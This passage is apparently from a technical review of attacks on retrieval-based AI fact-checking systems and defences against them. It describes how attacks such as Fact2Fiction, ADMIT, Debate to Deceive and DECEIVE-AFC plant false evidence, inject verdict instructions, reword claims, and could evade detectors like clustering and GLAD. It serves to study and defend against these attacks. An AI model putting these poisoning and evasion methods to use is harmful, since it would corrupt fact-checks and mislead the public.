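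The table compares Fact2Fiction with PoisonedRAG and three simpler attacks. "Repetition" plants the claim itself or, if the claim is true, a statement that it is false. "Instructions" is a basic prompt injection that tells the base model which verdict to give. For "Plain false text", a language model writes the text, with nothing added to match the search.

| Attack success rate | Simple, 1% | Simple, 8% | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% |
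|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 24.2% | 26.8% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Instructions | 34.7% | 40.0% | 19.3% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| Plain false text | 25.7% | 56.6% | 24.5% | 42.4% | 31.8% | 43.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 42.4% | 57.4% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 45.3% |
| Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |

Fact2Fiction is only one point ahead of PoisonedRAG on Simple at 1%, which makes sense because preparing for ten questions helps little against a system that asks only one. On the systems that split claims, it leads by 9 to 10 points at 1% and by about 15 to 21 points at 8%. At 8%, PoisonedRAG did 15 points worse on DEFAME than on Simple, but Fact2Fiction did only two points worse, so DEFAME loses most of the protection it got from splitting claims once the attacker splits them too.

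The rounding surplus can't explain Fact2Fiction's lead. Even if none of it was trimmed, it would add at most nine documents to the eight or so planted at a 1% rate, roughly doubling the total. PoisonedRAG at 2%, with twice as many documents, still succeeded slightly less often than Fact2Fiction at 1% (40.9% against 42.4% on DEFAME, and 43.1% against 46.0% on InFact).

He and colleagues also give PoisonedRAG's success rate on DEFAME at 1% as 33.5% in the main results but 25.2% in an appendix, for what appears to be the same set-up. They don't explain the difference, which is nearly as large as Fact2Fiction's lead in that set-up. Fact2Fiction is ahead with either figure, and its lead was statistically significant over at least five trials, but I would not read much into gaps of a few points elsewhere.

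Extra documents also helped Fact2Fiction more than PoisonedRAG. On DEFAME, PoisonedRAG's success rate reached 45.0% at a poisoning rate of 4% and then slipped to 42.4% at 8%, while Fact2Fiction's kept rising. He and colleagues attribute this to PoisonedRAG's extra documents being about the whole claim and mostly repeating each other, whereas Fact2Fiction can use extra documents on questions it hasn't yet covered. On InFact, however, Fact2Fiction had diminishing returns. Quadrupling the documents, from a poisoning rate of 2% to 8%, raised its success rate only from 54.5% to 59.9%.

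The system failure rate, which counts any wrong verdict, reached 74.7% on DEFAME and 77.0% on InFact at 8%. About a quarter of the verdicts were still correct, even though 95.1% of the documents DEFAME retrieved were false. The base model's training data may have covered some of these claims, since GPT-4o gets more than half of the AVeriTeC verdicts right without any evidence.

Fact2Fiction reports one success rate for both directions of attack, so it is unclear whether getting a false claim supported is easier than getting a true one refuted. This matters because most AVeriTeC claims are false, and the combined rate may overstate or understate how often an attacker can get a false claim supported.

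### Planted instructions and simple repetition

On the systems that split claims, telling the base model what verdict to give worked little better than repeating the claim. On DEFAME, these instructions were ahead by 1.5 points at 1% and 3.0 points at 8%. On InFact, they were ahead by 1.5 points at 1% but behind by 2.5 points at 8%. On Simple, they were clearly ahead, by 10.5 points at 1% and 13.2 points at 8%.

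He et al. argue that searches rarely return such instructions because they don't resemble real evidence. That can only partly explain why DEFAME mostly didn't give the verdict the instructions specified. At a poisoning rate of 1%, planted instructions made up 42.9% of the documents it retrieved, compared with 49.9% for the repetition attack.

A more likely reason is that the base model reads the instruction at the wrong step. The instruction is to give a verdict on the whole claim, but the model encounters it while summarising search results or answering a narrower question. By the time the model chooses a verdict, the instruction may no longer be in the record. He et al. didn't trace whether this happened. They also tested only one plain instruction, so their results don't show how well a more carefully written one would work.

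He and colleagues don't report a second run on clean evidence, which would show how many verdicts change by chance, but the repetition figures also give a rough upper limit. Repeating the claim changed only about 18% of DEFAME's verdicts to the attacker's choice, including any that changed by chance. Unless repetition made the system more accurate, chance can explain at most a minority of Fact2Fiction's successes.

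### Which steps of the attack matter

He and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to see what each contributes. Without answer planning, the attack writes false answers without using the justification. Without budget planning, it gives every question the same number of documents. Without query planning, it begins each document with the whole claim, as in PoisonedRAG.

| Attack success rate | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% |
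|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| Without answer planning | 40.9% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| Without budget planning | 34.6% | 59.6% | 33.6% | 56.9% |
| Without query planning | 39.4% | 49.4% | 43.4% | 47.8% |

With about eight planted documents, how the attacker divides them matters most. Spreading them evenly over as many as ten questions leaves hardly any for the decisive one. Against InFact, the attack with an even split did slightly worse than PoisonedRAG, which succeeded on 35.8% of claims. With 66 documents, there are enough for every question, and an even split lowers the success rate by only three or four percentage points.

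Query planning shows the opposite pattern, adding about three points at 1% but 12 to 14 at 8%. If every planted document opens with the whole claim, extra copies compete to be retrieved by the same searches. On InFact at 8%, matching planted documents to the likely searches raised their share of retrieved documents from 66.0% to 82.7%.

An attack's success depends on more than getting its documents retrieved. At a 1% poisoning rate on DEFAME, Fact2Fiction's documents made up 64.8% of the retrieved results and PoisonedRAG's 65.6%, yet Fact2Fiction's success rate was 8.9 percentage points higher. This is probably because more of its documents answered the question being asked.

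### What the justification gives away

Fact2Fiction describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which justifications raise the attack's success rate by up to 12.4 points. That figure is the effect of budget planning on InFact at a 1% poisoning rate. Answer planning, the other step that uses the justification, added only 1.5 points on DEFAME and 2.6 on InFact at that rate. An attacker with few documents therefore seems to benefit mainly from learning which question decided the verdict, and less from learning the exact reasoning.

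It's hard to say how much safer a system would be if it kept its justifications secret, because He and colleagues removed answer planning and budget planning one at a time and never tested an attacker who had seen no justification. Such an attacker would lose both advantages, but wouldn't have to divide the documents evenly, because a language model could guess the important questions from the claim alone. For the Connery letter, its origin is a fairly obvious candidate.

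The attacker may also find the reasoning elsewhere. The code for DEFAME and InFact is available, so an attacker could run a copy and read the justifications it produces. For claims that journalists have already checked, the decisive evidence is often public, as with the Snopes article that traces the letter to Scoopertino.

Withholding justifications would also do harm on every claim, including the many that nobody attacks. Readers would have to accept verdicts they couldn't check, and the system's operators would find it harder to notice a verdict based on bad sources. Since budget planning gained an attacker with many documents only three or four points, withholding justifications seems to do more harm than good.

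An operator could perhaps use the justifications for defence instead. Fact2Fiction needs the system to check the claim twice, once before the planted documents are in place and once after. An operator who keeps the first justification could send a later check to a human if it reverses the verdict because of newly published pages. He et al. didn't test this defence, and it would fail if the attacker got the first justification from a private copy of the system.

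### Paraphrasing, clustering and perplexity

He and colleagues tested two defences at a poisoning rate of 1%. The table gives the attack success rate, with the system failure rate in brackets.

| System and attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5% (47.6%) | 34.2% (47.6%) | 10.0% (35.3%) |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4% (55.8%) | 39.4% (56.1%) | 26.0% (47.2%) |
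| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8% (53.6%) | 35.4% (54.7%) | 13.9% (29.6%) |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0% (65.3%) | 39.4% (59.9%) | 26.6% (47.5%) |

Paraphrasing rewords the claim before the system checks it, so that documents prepared for the original wording might no longer match. This had almost no effect on PoisonedRAG, even though its documents begin with the exact claim, because the searches compare meaning and a good paraphrase preserves it. Fact2Fiction lost 3.0 points on DEFAME and 6.6 on InFact.

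Clustering works better. It relies on planted documents being more alike than real ones, because the same model wrote them for the same purpose. After each search, the defence converts the retrieved documents into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), sorts them into two groups by similarity, and discards a group if its documents are suspiciously similar. On DEFAME, this cut the planted share of retrieved documents from 65.6% to 13.4% for PoisonedRAG, but only from 64.8% to 46.2% for Fact2Fiction. According to He and colleagues, Fact2Fiction's documents may be harder to catch because they answer different questions and so vary more.

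This advantage might shrink in a larger attack. At 8%, about 66 documents share at most ten planned answers, so several near-copies could turn up in the same search. Clustering should then find them more easily, but He and colleagues report results for the defences only at 1%.

Clustering looks less effective when judged by the failure rate, the share of verdicts that are wrong. On DEFAME, it lowered Fact2Fiction's success rate by 16.4 points but the failure rate by only 8.6. Many claims apparently ended in "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" instead of the attacker's verdict. That may still suit an attacker who only wants to prevent a clear refutation.

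It is also unclear how much good evidence the filter discards. Honest pages can be similar too, for example when many newspapers print the same agency report, and He and colleagues don't report how accurate the systems were with clustering on and no attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) shows that defences can stop attacks without recognising false content. Its defences for a question-answering system on building rules cut attack success to zero by filtering documents by origin and refusing to answer. Studies that report a low attack success rate should therefore also report the number of refusals and the accuracy on clean evidence.

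He and colleagues also examined perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N words (or word pieces) of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

A text has a perplexity of 20 if a language model gives every word a probability of 1/20. Random strings of characters score much higher, so a filter can remove them. Fact2Fiction's documents are ordinary sentences written by a language model, so their GPT-2 scores largely overlapped with those of clean documents. Any threshold that removed most of the planted documents would also remove much of the real evidence. He et al. compared only the distributions of scores and didn't run DEFAME or InFact with the filter.

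Zou and colleagues had already found paraphrasing and perplexity filters inadequate against PoisonedRAG in ordinary question answering. Newer defences may do better, but it's hard to tell from the available tests. *RAGuard* (2026) trains the search component on artificial false documents and adds a second check that measures how the answer changes when documents are removed. The full defence was tested on one question-answering dataset, and the paper lists comparison with PoisonedRAG and defence against several coordinated documents as open problems. The second check also gives weaker signals on questions that need several pieces of evidence, which are common in fact-checking, because removing an honest document can change those answers too.

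### Other base models and newer tests

He and colleagues repeated the DEFAME experiment with two other base models, while the attacker continued to use GPT-4o-mini.

| DEFAME's base model | Claims | PoisonedRAG, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 269 | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 263 | 21.4% | 24.4% | 29.4% | 46.0% |
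| DeepSeek-V3 | 294 | 21.8% | 25.5% | 28.9% | 46.6% |

The Fact2Fiction paper concludes that its attack works regardless of the model. The attack did beat PoisonedRAG every time, but its success rate was about 17 percentage points lower on Gemini and DeepSeek than on GPT-4o-mini, and its lead over PoisonedRAG shrank to three or four points at a 1% poisoning rate. Retrieval explains only a little of this. At an 8% poisoning rate, planted documents still made up 87.5% of the results with Gemini and 90.3% with DeepSeek, so these models received almost as much false evidence as GPT-4o-mini but changed their verdicts less often.

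A better model helps the attacker as well. When DeepSeek-V3 planned the attack and DEFAME still used GPT-4o-mini, Fact2Fiction's success rose to 50.9% at 1% and 70.6% at 8%. The Fact2Fiction paper doesn't report a test with the stronger model on both sides, though that is probably the more realistic case. Changing the search component mattered much less. With a newer embedding model, success at 1% was 40.9% on DEFAME and 46.0% on InFact.

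These models are all old now, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of Fact2Fiction on the models of 2026. The closest test for fact-checking is in *GPE* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who give different methods the same claims and documents and vary the proportion of false evidence. Some of the false evidence follows PoisonedRAG, some consists of real documents with altered dates, amounts or causes, and some contains instructions. They found weaknesses that tests on clean evidence had missed. But none of their attacks uses the system's justification, and the benchmark supplies the evidence itself, so it doesn't test whether an attacker can predict the system's searches.

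In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on product recommendations. Most of the agents were built on models from 2026. The researchers planted pages promoting invented brands among 72,039 real pages. Some planted pages only made a false claim, others put it in a normal-looking guide or review, and the most elaborate added ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to confirm it. They kept the number of planted pages the same.

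The agents became worse at recognising false evidence as more evidence seemed to confirm it. They were less likely to endorse an invented brand when they searched over several rounds than when they read a fixed set of pages. A warning in the prompt made them check more, but agents that had already accepted a brand rarely corrected themselves. Fact2Fiction also relies on false statements that seem to confirm each other, so newer models probably remain vulnerable to some extent. But choosing a fitness tracker is a different task from judging a claim, and these results don't show how often the attack would succeed against DEFAME or InFact today.

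### What direct access to the evidence store leaves out

The Fact2Fiction experiments differ most from a real attack in that they put the planted documents straight into the evidence store, where the search ranked everything by similarity to the query. Other factors can also affect a page's rank on a live search engine, so a 30-word text that opens with someone else's search query might rank poorly there. Query planning, which contributed 12 to 14 points at the higher poisoning rate, is the step most likely to become less effective.

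The success rates therefore apply to attacks that have already got past the search engine. At 8% on DEFAME, the attacker had also pushed nearly all the clean documents out of the results. On the live web, the Snopes article about the Connery letter would probably still appear, and the false documents would have to outweigh it.

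## False evidence that competes with true evidence: ADMIT and Debate to Deceive

When a search returns both the Snopes article about the Connery letter and a false recollection by a supposed Apple employee, the base model has to choose which one to rely on. Fact2Fiction crowded out the real evidence, but an attacker who can publish only one or two pages can't do that, so the planted pages have to compete with it. In a single check, the base model reads a handful of short passages, some real and some planted, and gives a verdict.

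The problem is older than the current systems. Du and colleagues (2022) examined synthetic disinformation as a threat to automated fact-checkers. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) classifies ways of manipulating evidence and distinguishes planting false evidence from camouflaging true evidence. In one example, a claim names the wrong host of the television show Weekly Idol, while the real evidence names the two actual hosts. When Abdelnabi and Fritz planted a sentence naming the wrong host together with Kim Jong Un, the verdict changed to "supported", although the real sentence was still there. For camouflage, they rewrote the real sentence to mention only "a comedian and a rapper", which was true but too vague to support or refute the claim, and the verdict became "not enough evidence".

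Camouflage requires the attacker to edit the real source, which is possible on Wikipedia but not on Snopes, while planting evidence requires only a place to publish. The verifier in the Weekly Idol example seems to have matched the name without accounting for how absurd the rest of the text was. Current language models would probably detect that the mention of Kim Jong Un is out of place, so newer attacks use more plausible text.

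### What the base model has to weigh

When two passages disagree, a model can compare how directly each one addresses the claim, how many other passages agree with it, how authoritative it sounds, and whether it fits what the model learned in training. These criteria are sensible when nobody has tampered with the evidence. But an attacker fully controls how directly a planted passage addresses the claim and how authoritative it sounds, and can influence how many passages agree with it by planting more.

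*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that cats or dogs can spread COVID-19 to humans. The real evidence was a health agency's advice that there was currently no evidence of animals playing a substantial role in spreading the virus. When a planted passage referred vaguely to emerging animal studies, GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, both still refuted the claim. Both models supported it when a second planted passage attributed the finding to two named health authorities and included a date, a number of cases and a revised risk level.

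The second passage can mislead a model without showing that the real evidence was wrong. "There is currently no evidence" can be true one year and outdated the next, so it is reasonable to prefer a later, more specific official statement. But a model can't detect from the text alone that the statement was made up. Wu and colleagues supplied only text, and they acknowledge that real fact-checkers also use the publisher and date to judge credibility. A system that checks sources should give much less weight to a supposed health agency statement from an unknown website.

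A planted passage can still fail when the real passages agree. For the claim that the sea level around Tuvalu isn't rising, a planted passage described a leaked government report with corrected measurements. o1-mini mentioned the report in its explanation but refuted the claim because most of the other evidence pointed to a rise.

### How ADMIT revises a passage

ADMIT assumes that the attacker can add a few short passages to the evidence store but can't see or query the fact-checking system. The attacker therefore builds a rough copy of the system. A program writes search queries for the claim, collects web passages of up to 50 words, and keeps three that contradict the attacker's desired verdict. These stand in for the real evidence that the system will probably find. If the web has nothing suitable, a language model can write the passages instead.

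An attacking model then writes a false passage, and a stand-in verifier judges the claim from this passage and the three real ones. If the stand-in gives the desired verdict, the passage is ready. Otherwise, the attacking model receives the failed passage, the opposing evidence and the verdict, analyzes why the passage failed, and tries again, for up to 50 rounds. Every three rounds, the program clears the earlier attempts from memory, because the model otherwise tends to change only a few words of a failed passage.

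For the claim that Amsterdam isn't the capital of the Netherlands, the loop's first attempt flatly denied that it was, and the stand-in rejected it. Several other attempts invented legal or historical reasons and also failed. The successful version admitted that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital but stressed that the government sits in The Hague, which one of the real passages had already mentioned. This version was mostly true and worked by exaggerating the importance of a real distinction, so a detector that looks for invented facts would find little in it.

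The loop is cheap, averaging 1.3 cents per successful passage. Of 100 claims from FEVER, 41 needed only one attempt to convince the stand-in, and 65 needed no more than five. ADMIT puts search queries at the start of the passages to get them retrieved, much as Fact2Fiction does. When the system read ten passages per claim, at least 99% of the planted ones were among them.

### How many real passages it takes to resist

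Wu and colleagues tested ADMIT on 100 claims from each of four datasets: FEVER, Climate-FEVER, SciFact and HealthVer. They used eleven base models and planted one to five passages per claim. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the system's verdict on clean evidence from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse, even if that original verdict was wrong.

ADMIT reports an average success rate of 86% at a poisoning rate of about one in a million. This rate is the planted passages' share of the whole database, which for FEVER is five in 5,416,568. SciFact has only 5,183 passages, so five planted passages are a share about a thousand times larger. The attack works about as well on both, so the size of the database hardly matters, as with PoisonedRAG.

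The 86% matches the setting in which the system reads five passages and the attacker plants five, so almost no real evidence is left to compete with the planted passages. The table shows success rates for four of the models, averaged over the four datasets.

| Base model | Reads 5, 1 planted | Reads 5, 3 planted | Reads 5, 4 planted | Reads 5, 5 planted | Reads 10, 1 planted | Reads 10, 5 planted |
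|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 64% | 66% | 84% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 53% | 61% | 85% | 33% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 65% | 68% | 87% | 46% | 71% |
| Mistral Small | 47% | 76% | 77% | 89% | 55% | 83% |

With GPT-4o, increasing the number of planted passages from three to four out of five raised the attack's success rate by only two points. Replacing the last real passage raised it by another 18 points. On SciFact alone, replacing that passage raised the rate from 56% to 95%. One real passage therefore gives substantial protection, even alongside four planted ones.

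Additional real passages helped surprisingly little. GPT-4o and Gemini each resisted about as well with one real passage out of five as with five out of ten. A single planted passage was also just as effective among ten as among five. This is probably because the search ranks the most useful real passage first, and those further down are less relevant to the claim. For instance, part of the clean evidence that Wu and colleagues print for a claim about fatty acids and eczema concerns calcium signalling in cells. Reading more results is a poor defence if the extra results don't address the claim.

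Wu and colleagues found that one planted passage among ten changed about half the verdicts across eleven models, all from early 2025 or before. The attack succeeded on 50% of claims for the reasoning models, 56% for the other open models and 39% for the commercial ones. These ten-passage results don't support their claim that reasoning models are more vulnerable than the other kinds.

GPT-4o was one of the harder targets to attack, even though it also served as the stand-in. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know which base model a system uses.

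### How much the loop adds

The revision loop makes ADMIT more successful, but by less than some of the reported figures. When GPT-4o read ten passages, one ADMIT passage succeeded on 38% of claims and one PoisonedRAG passage on 27%. With five passages, the figures were 68% and 57%. Wu and colleagues report an average lead for ADMIT over PoisonedRAG of 8 to 14 points in their main results but 20 to 24 points in their analysis of the loop. The smaller figures fit their tables better.

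A much simpler attack came close to ADMIT when the attacker had only one passage. CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, plants the claim that many sources are outdated and that the latest data show the opposite. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 35% of claims with one passage but only 43% with five, well behind ADMIT. Plain instructions to give a particular verdict succeeded on 14% with one passage and 8% with five, so GPT-4o was much better at ignoring commands than at rejecting false information.

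Searching in several steps didn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues attacked ReAct, a type of agent that alternates between searching, reading and reasoning. With one planted passage per claim, the attack succeeded 37% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset, and with five it succeeded 88% to 94% of the time. They think such agents keep working towards a definite answer when they should report that the evidence conflicts. But the agent could search only the poisoned store. On the web, a second search might find a source that the attacker couldn't reach.

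### What the model already knows

Wu and colleagues tested how much the base model's own knowledge matters by comparing GPT-4o's verdict without any evidence, its verdict with clean evidence and the true label. ADMIT succeeded on 52% of claims when all three agreed and on 75% when the two verdicts differed. The rate was 98% when neither the model nor the evidence could settle the claim.

The last group includes a claim about an American general's class rank. The model had no information about it and the search found none, so a planted passage would have no other evidence to compete with. News claims often have the same problem at first, because they concern events after the model's training and reliable reports may not exist yet.

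Even 52% is high, given that the model's own knowledge was correct and the evidence it received included real support for the right answer. Instructing the base model to judge only from the evidence may be part of the cause. This keeps the model from relying on outdated knowledge, but it also rules out using correct knowledge, which is the model's best reason to doubt false evidence.

Some of the successful attacks may have confused the model rather than persuaded it. One claim was that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic. The planted passage stated that Alabama does too. o1-mini answered "refuted", but explained that only Florida borders both and that the evidence didn't support the statement about Alabama. It had apparently judged the planted passage instead of the claim. This example contradicts Wu and colleagues' report that every successful attack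 came with an explanation that matched the false verdict. Comparing the explanation with the verdict before publishing would catch such a case.

### Filters for fluent text

Wu and colleagues tested FakeWatch, a classifier trained on real and fake news, and it labelled nearly all of the ADMIT passages as real. A perplexity filter did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.23, because the planted passages were usually more predictable than the real ones. Reversing the filter to flag unusually predictable text would give an AUC of 0.77 on the same data. But it would also flag well-edited press releases, and an attacker could easily evade it by making the writing rougher.

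The most successful defence tested against ADMIT made more use of the model's own knowledge. The model first writes a passage from memory. The system then groups this passage and the retrieved ones by content, has the model answer from each group with a confidence score, and takes the most confident answer. With five planted passages, this defence cut ADMIT's success rate from 63% to 33% on FEVER and from 82% to 62% on SciFact. The drop may be smaller on SciFact because the model knows less about science. Judging every passage separately and taking a vote made the attack more successful, which is a problem with the aggregation step.

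### Two agents debate what to plant

A model that revises its own writing alone can get stuck on its first idea. *Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the attacking model an opponent. One language model argues for the correct label and another for the label the attacker wants. They begin with definitions and facts, then move to the standard arguments and replies, new points and rebuttals, and a summary. The attacking model's summary, written after its opponent has raised the obvious objections, becomes the planted passage.

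Before each turn, a debater chooses whether to rely mainly on logic, emotion or authority. A judge, also a language model, scores the resulting text, and the program adjusts the chance of choosing each style:

new probability = old probability × exp(η × δ) / Z

Here δ is the style's estimated advantage over the average, η is the learning rate, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all three styles start at one third, η is 1, and their values of δ are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the new probabilities are about 51%, 31% and 19%. The value of δ combines the judge's score, the cost of producing the text, and an estimate of how well the style does against the opponent's. Huang and colleagues assume that each style beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors.

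After the debate, the passage goes to the target model. If the verdict doesn't change, the attacking side can rewrite the passage using the verdict as feedback. This requires more access than ADMIT does, since ADMIT never queries its target.

### Near-perfect results without competition

Huang and colleagues used the same four datasets as ADMIT. Without defences, the attack succeeded on every claim with three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) and on 88% with Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded in 98.8% of attacks when Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, served as the debaters, the judge and the target. By their count, only 13 of 1,600 passages failed to change the target's verdict. In another 11 cases, the model's safety training led the debater to refuse to argue for a clear health falsehood.

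The success rate here is the share of attacks that end in the attacker's label, including claims the target would have got wrong anyway. Huang and colleagues estimate from a sample that the target gave the false label in 23.5% of cases with no passage. Excluding these cases changes the success rate only slightly, to 99.0%.

However, the experiment places the text directly in the evidence field, so no search has to find it. In the Qwen3-32B tests, the target saw only the claim and the planted passage, so the false evidence had no true evidence to compete with. Huang and colleagues argue that this matches a deployed system that takes in false evidence without a matching rebuttal. That can happen, especially with new or obscure claims, but a model told to judge by the evidence has little basis for a different answer when all its evidence is false. The fair comparison is with ADMIT's results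 when planted passages filled nearly all the places, and those results were also very high. It is still unknown whether a debated passage would beat the Snopes article more often than an ADMIT passage would.

The debate's contribution is also hard to judge. In one comparison, two debaters succeeded on 80% of 210 claims within ten attempts, and a single agent on only 18%. But ADMIT, which also uses a single agent, reached 81% to 85% on the four small models in the same study, so the single agent in that comparison was probably weak. The choice of styles mattered little with Qwen3-32B. Adaptive choice succeeded in 97.9% of debates and random choice in 95.6%, and the styles differed by at most two points in head-to-head tests. These results are hard to reconcile with a separate test, in which removing the game-theoretic part cut the success rate to 75% without defences and to zero against a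 language model that looked for suspicious text.

Defences aimed at manipulative prompts did little against debated passages. The most effective, known-answer detection, uses reference answers to detect when a text has diverted the model from its task. It completely stopped AutoDAN, an older template-based attack, but debated passages still succeeded 84.5% to 97.0% of the time on the small models. Such a detector has little to find in these passages, as with other attacks by content. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded more often with each defence than with none, which suggests that differences of about ten points in these tests don't mean much.

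### Detecting the passage that doesn't fit

A filter could compare the retrieved passages with each other instead of looking for signs of manipulation in each one. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) built such a filter, GLAD, in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*. It gives each of 20 retrieved sentences a suspicion score and passes the ten least suspicious to the verifier.

For half of the score, GLAD converts the sentences into embeddings and calculates each one's average similarity in meaning to the other 19. A false sentence has to resemble the claim to be retrieved, but if it contradicts the other evidence, its average similarity should be slightly lower.

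The other half measures vocabulary. GLAD sorts the sentences into three groups by the words they use and treats the largest group as genuine. It then calculates

vocabulary score = 0.6 × distance from the largest group + 0.4 × (1 − size of own group / 20)

A sentence in a group of 14 at a distance of 0.3 scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.30. A sentence in a group of three at a distance of 0.8 scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.82. GLAD rescales both halves to a range of 0 to 1 and averages them.

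Unlike in ADMIT, Qazi and colleagues planted false sentences only in the evidence used to train the verifier, a small classifier called DeBERTa, and tested it with clean evidence. For each training claim, another language model wrote five sentences that pushed towards the wrong label. The verifier presumably learned to associate true claims with evidence against them, and later made mistakes on clean evidence. An attacker would have to act before training, and the attack wouldn't affect a system that uses a general language model without further training. The filter itself could run on any set of search results.

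The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs on two datasets, RAWFC with three labels and LIAR-RAW with six. Nomic and Qwen are the embedding models used for the search.

| Dataset and search | Clean | Contaminated | Contaminated, with GLAD | Clean, with GLAD | Planted sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 0.561 | 85% |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 86% |
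| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 0.270 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 0.269 | 70% |

On LIAR-RAW, contamination halved the score, and GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the loss. On RAWFC, the loss was about as large as the normal variation between runs, so the recovery there is weak evidence that GLAD helps.

GLAD's detection rates of 70% to 86% are less impressive given that it always discards ten of the 20 sentences. Discarding ten at random would remove about 50% of the planted ones. GLAD does clearly better than that, but it also discards a lot of genuine evidence. If four sentences are planted and GLAD catches three, it also discards seven genuine sentences, or 44% of the genuine evidence. When there is no attack, all ten discarded sentences are genuine.

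Qazi and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but they show that using GLAD on clean evidence changed the F1 score by at most 0.012, which is within the variation between runs. The evidence it removed from these datasets was therefore mostly dispensable. That may not be true for a claim that depends on a single source. If most search results repeat the Connery letter as genuine, GLAD might discard the article that traces it to a satirical site because that article doesn't match the others.

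### An attacker who knows the detector

Qazi and colleagues wrote their false sentences without considering GLAD, and they say the most pressing next step is to test against an adaptive attacker. They suggest that such an attacker could use the same vocabulary as the genuine evidence while keeping the meaning close to the claim.

This seems feasible. In their tests, vocabulary alone removed only 17% to 27% of the planted sentences, far fewer than random choice would, and it helped only in combination with meaning. ADMIT also uses real evidence to write its passages, and Wu and colleagues found that planted passages shared as many words with each other as clean ones did. The Amsterdam passage, which mostly repeats true statements, would probably not stand out in meaning either. Nobody has tested ADMIT against GLAD, but an attacker could run the published code on a mock set of search results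 and keep only the passages that get through. The attacker would have to guess which real sentences the search will return, a step already in ADMIT's loop.

GLAD assumes that the largest group of sentences is genuine, so an attacker who plants more passages could make it remove real evidence. For example, if 12 of the 20 sentences are planted and resemble each other, they form the largest group. Clustering in the Fact2Fiction experiments followed nearly the opposite rule and discarded groups whose members were suspiciously alike. A system could apply both rules, but each would discard more real evidence.

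An attacker can keep revising a passage to get past detectors that examine only the text, but the passage's origin is harder to change. Wu and colleagues recommend tracking where evidence comes from, and Abdelnabi and Fritz propose relying on several credible sources and detecting "circular verification". Neither study tested these ideas as a defence. Such a defence would also have to treat ten websites that repeat one invented press release as a single source.

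## Rewording a claim to misdirect search and reasoning: DECEIVE-AFC

An attacker can mislead a fact-checking system by rewording the claim, without having to publish evidence and get a search to return it. The system reads the claim first and bases its searches and reasoning on the wording, so the attacker looks for wording that conveys the same falsehood to people but leads the system to the wrong verdict.

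In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) reword claims to mislead fact-checking systems that search the web. The attacker can submit claims and read the results, but can't see inside the system or change its evidence. Ou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to plant evidence on the open web. That is disputed, but rewording a claim takes less effort. The reworded claim should keep its original facts but get a wrong verdict. The system's justification must also be relevant to the claim, because an irrelevant one would alert a human reader.

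The attack works only if the system receives the attacker's wording, for example when someone pastes a post into a fact-checking bot. It fails if the user describes the rumour in their own words.

### Three families of rewording

Take the harmless false claim "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" (it opened in 1889). The rewrites below are made up for illustration.

| Family | Reworded claim | Step it affects |
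|---|---|---|
| Weaker search queries | The wrought-iron edifice on the Champ de Mars first admitted visitors in 1899. | Writing queries and finding evidence |
| Harder reasoning | It is not true that the Eiffel Tower, which has three visitor levels, did not open in 1899. | Reading the evidence and choosing a verdict |
| Indirect references | The Paris tower named after the engineer behind the Statue of Liberty's frame opened the year before Paris first hosted the Olympics. | The whole process, which now needs several lookups |

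To weaken the search, DECEIVE-AFC uses rare synonyms, descriptions in place of names, irrelevant background details, and sentences that spread the important words over several clauses. The base model writes its queries from the claim, so if the claim doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, the queries may not either. This would do little harm here, because any current model would recognise the tower, but it could do more harm if the claim described a local politician the model couldn't identify.

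Rewording can make a claim harder to reason about without disrupting the search. DECEIVE-AFC adds true but irrelevant statements, nests clauses, phrases the claim as conditional or speculative, or uses double negatives. The system may find a page that gives 1889 as the opening year and still answer "supported" because it missed a "not".

Indirect references turn a one-step check into several steps. To check the claim about the tower, the system has to identify the engineer, find the tower that carries his name, and look up when Paris first hosted the Olympics and when the tower opened. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently, all four succeed only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. A system that writes questions about the claim is fairly well suited to this, as long as its questions cover every step.

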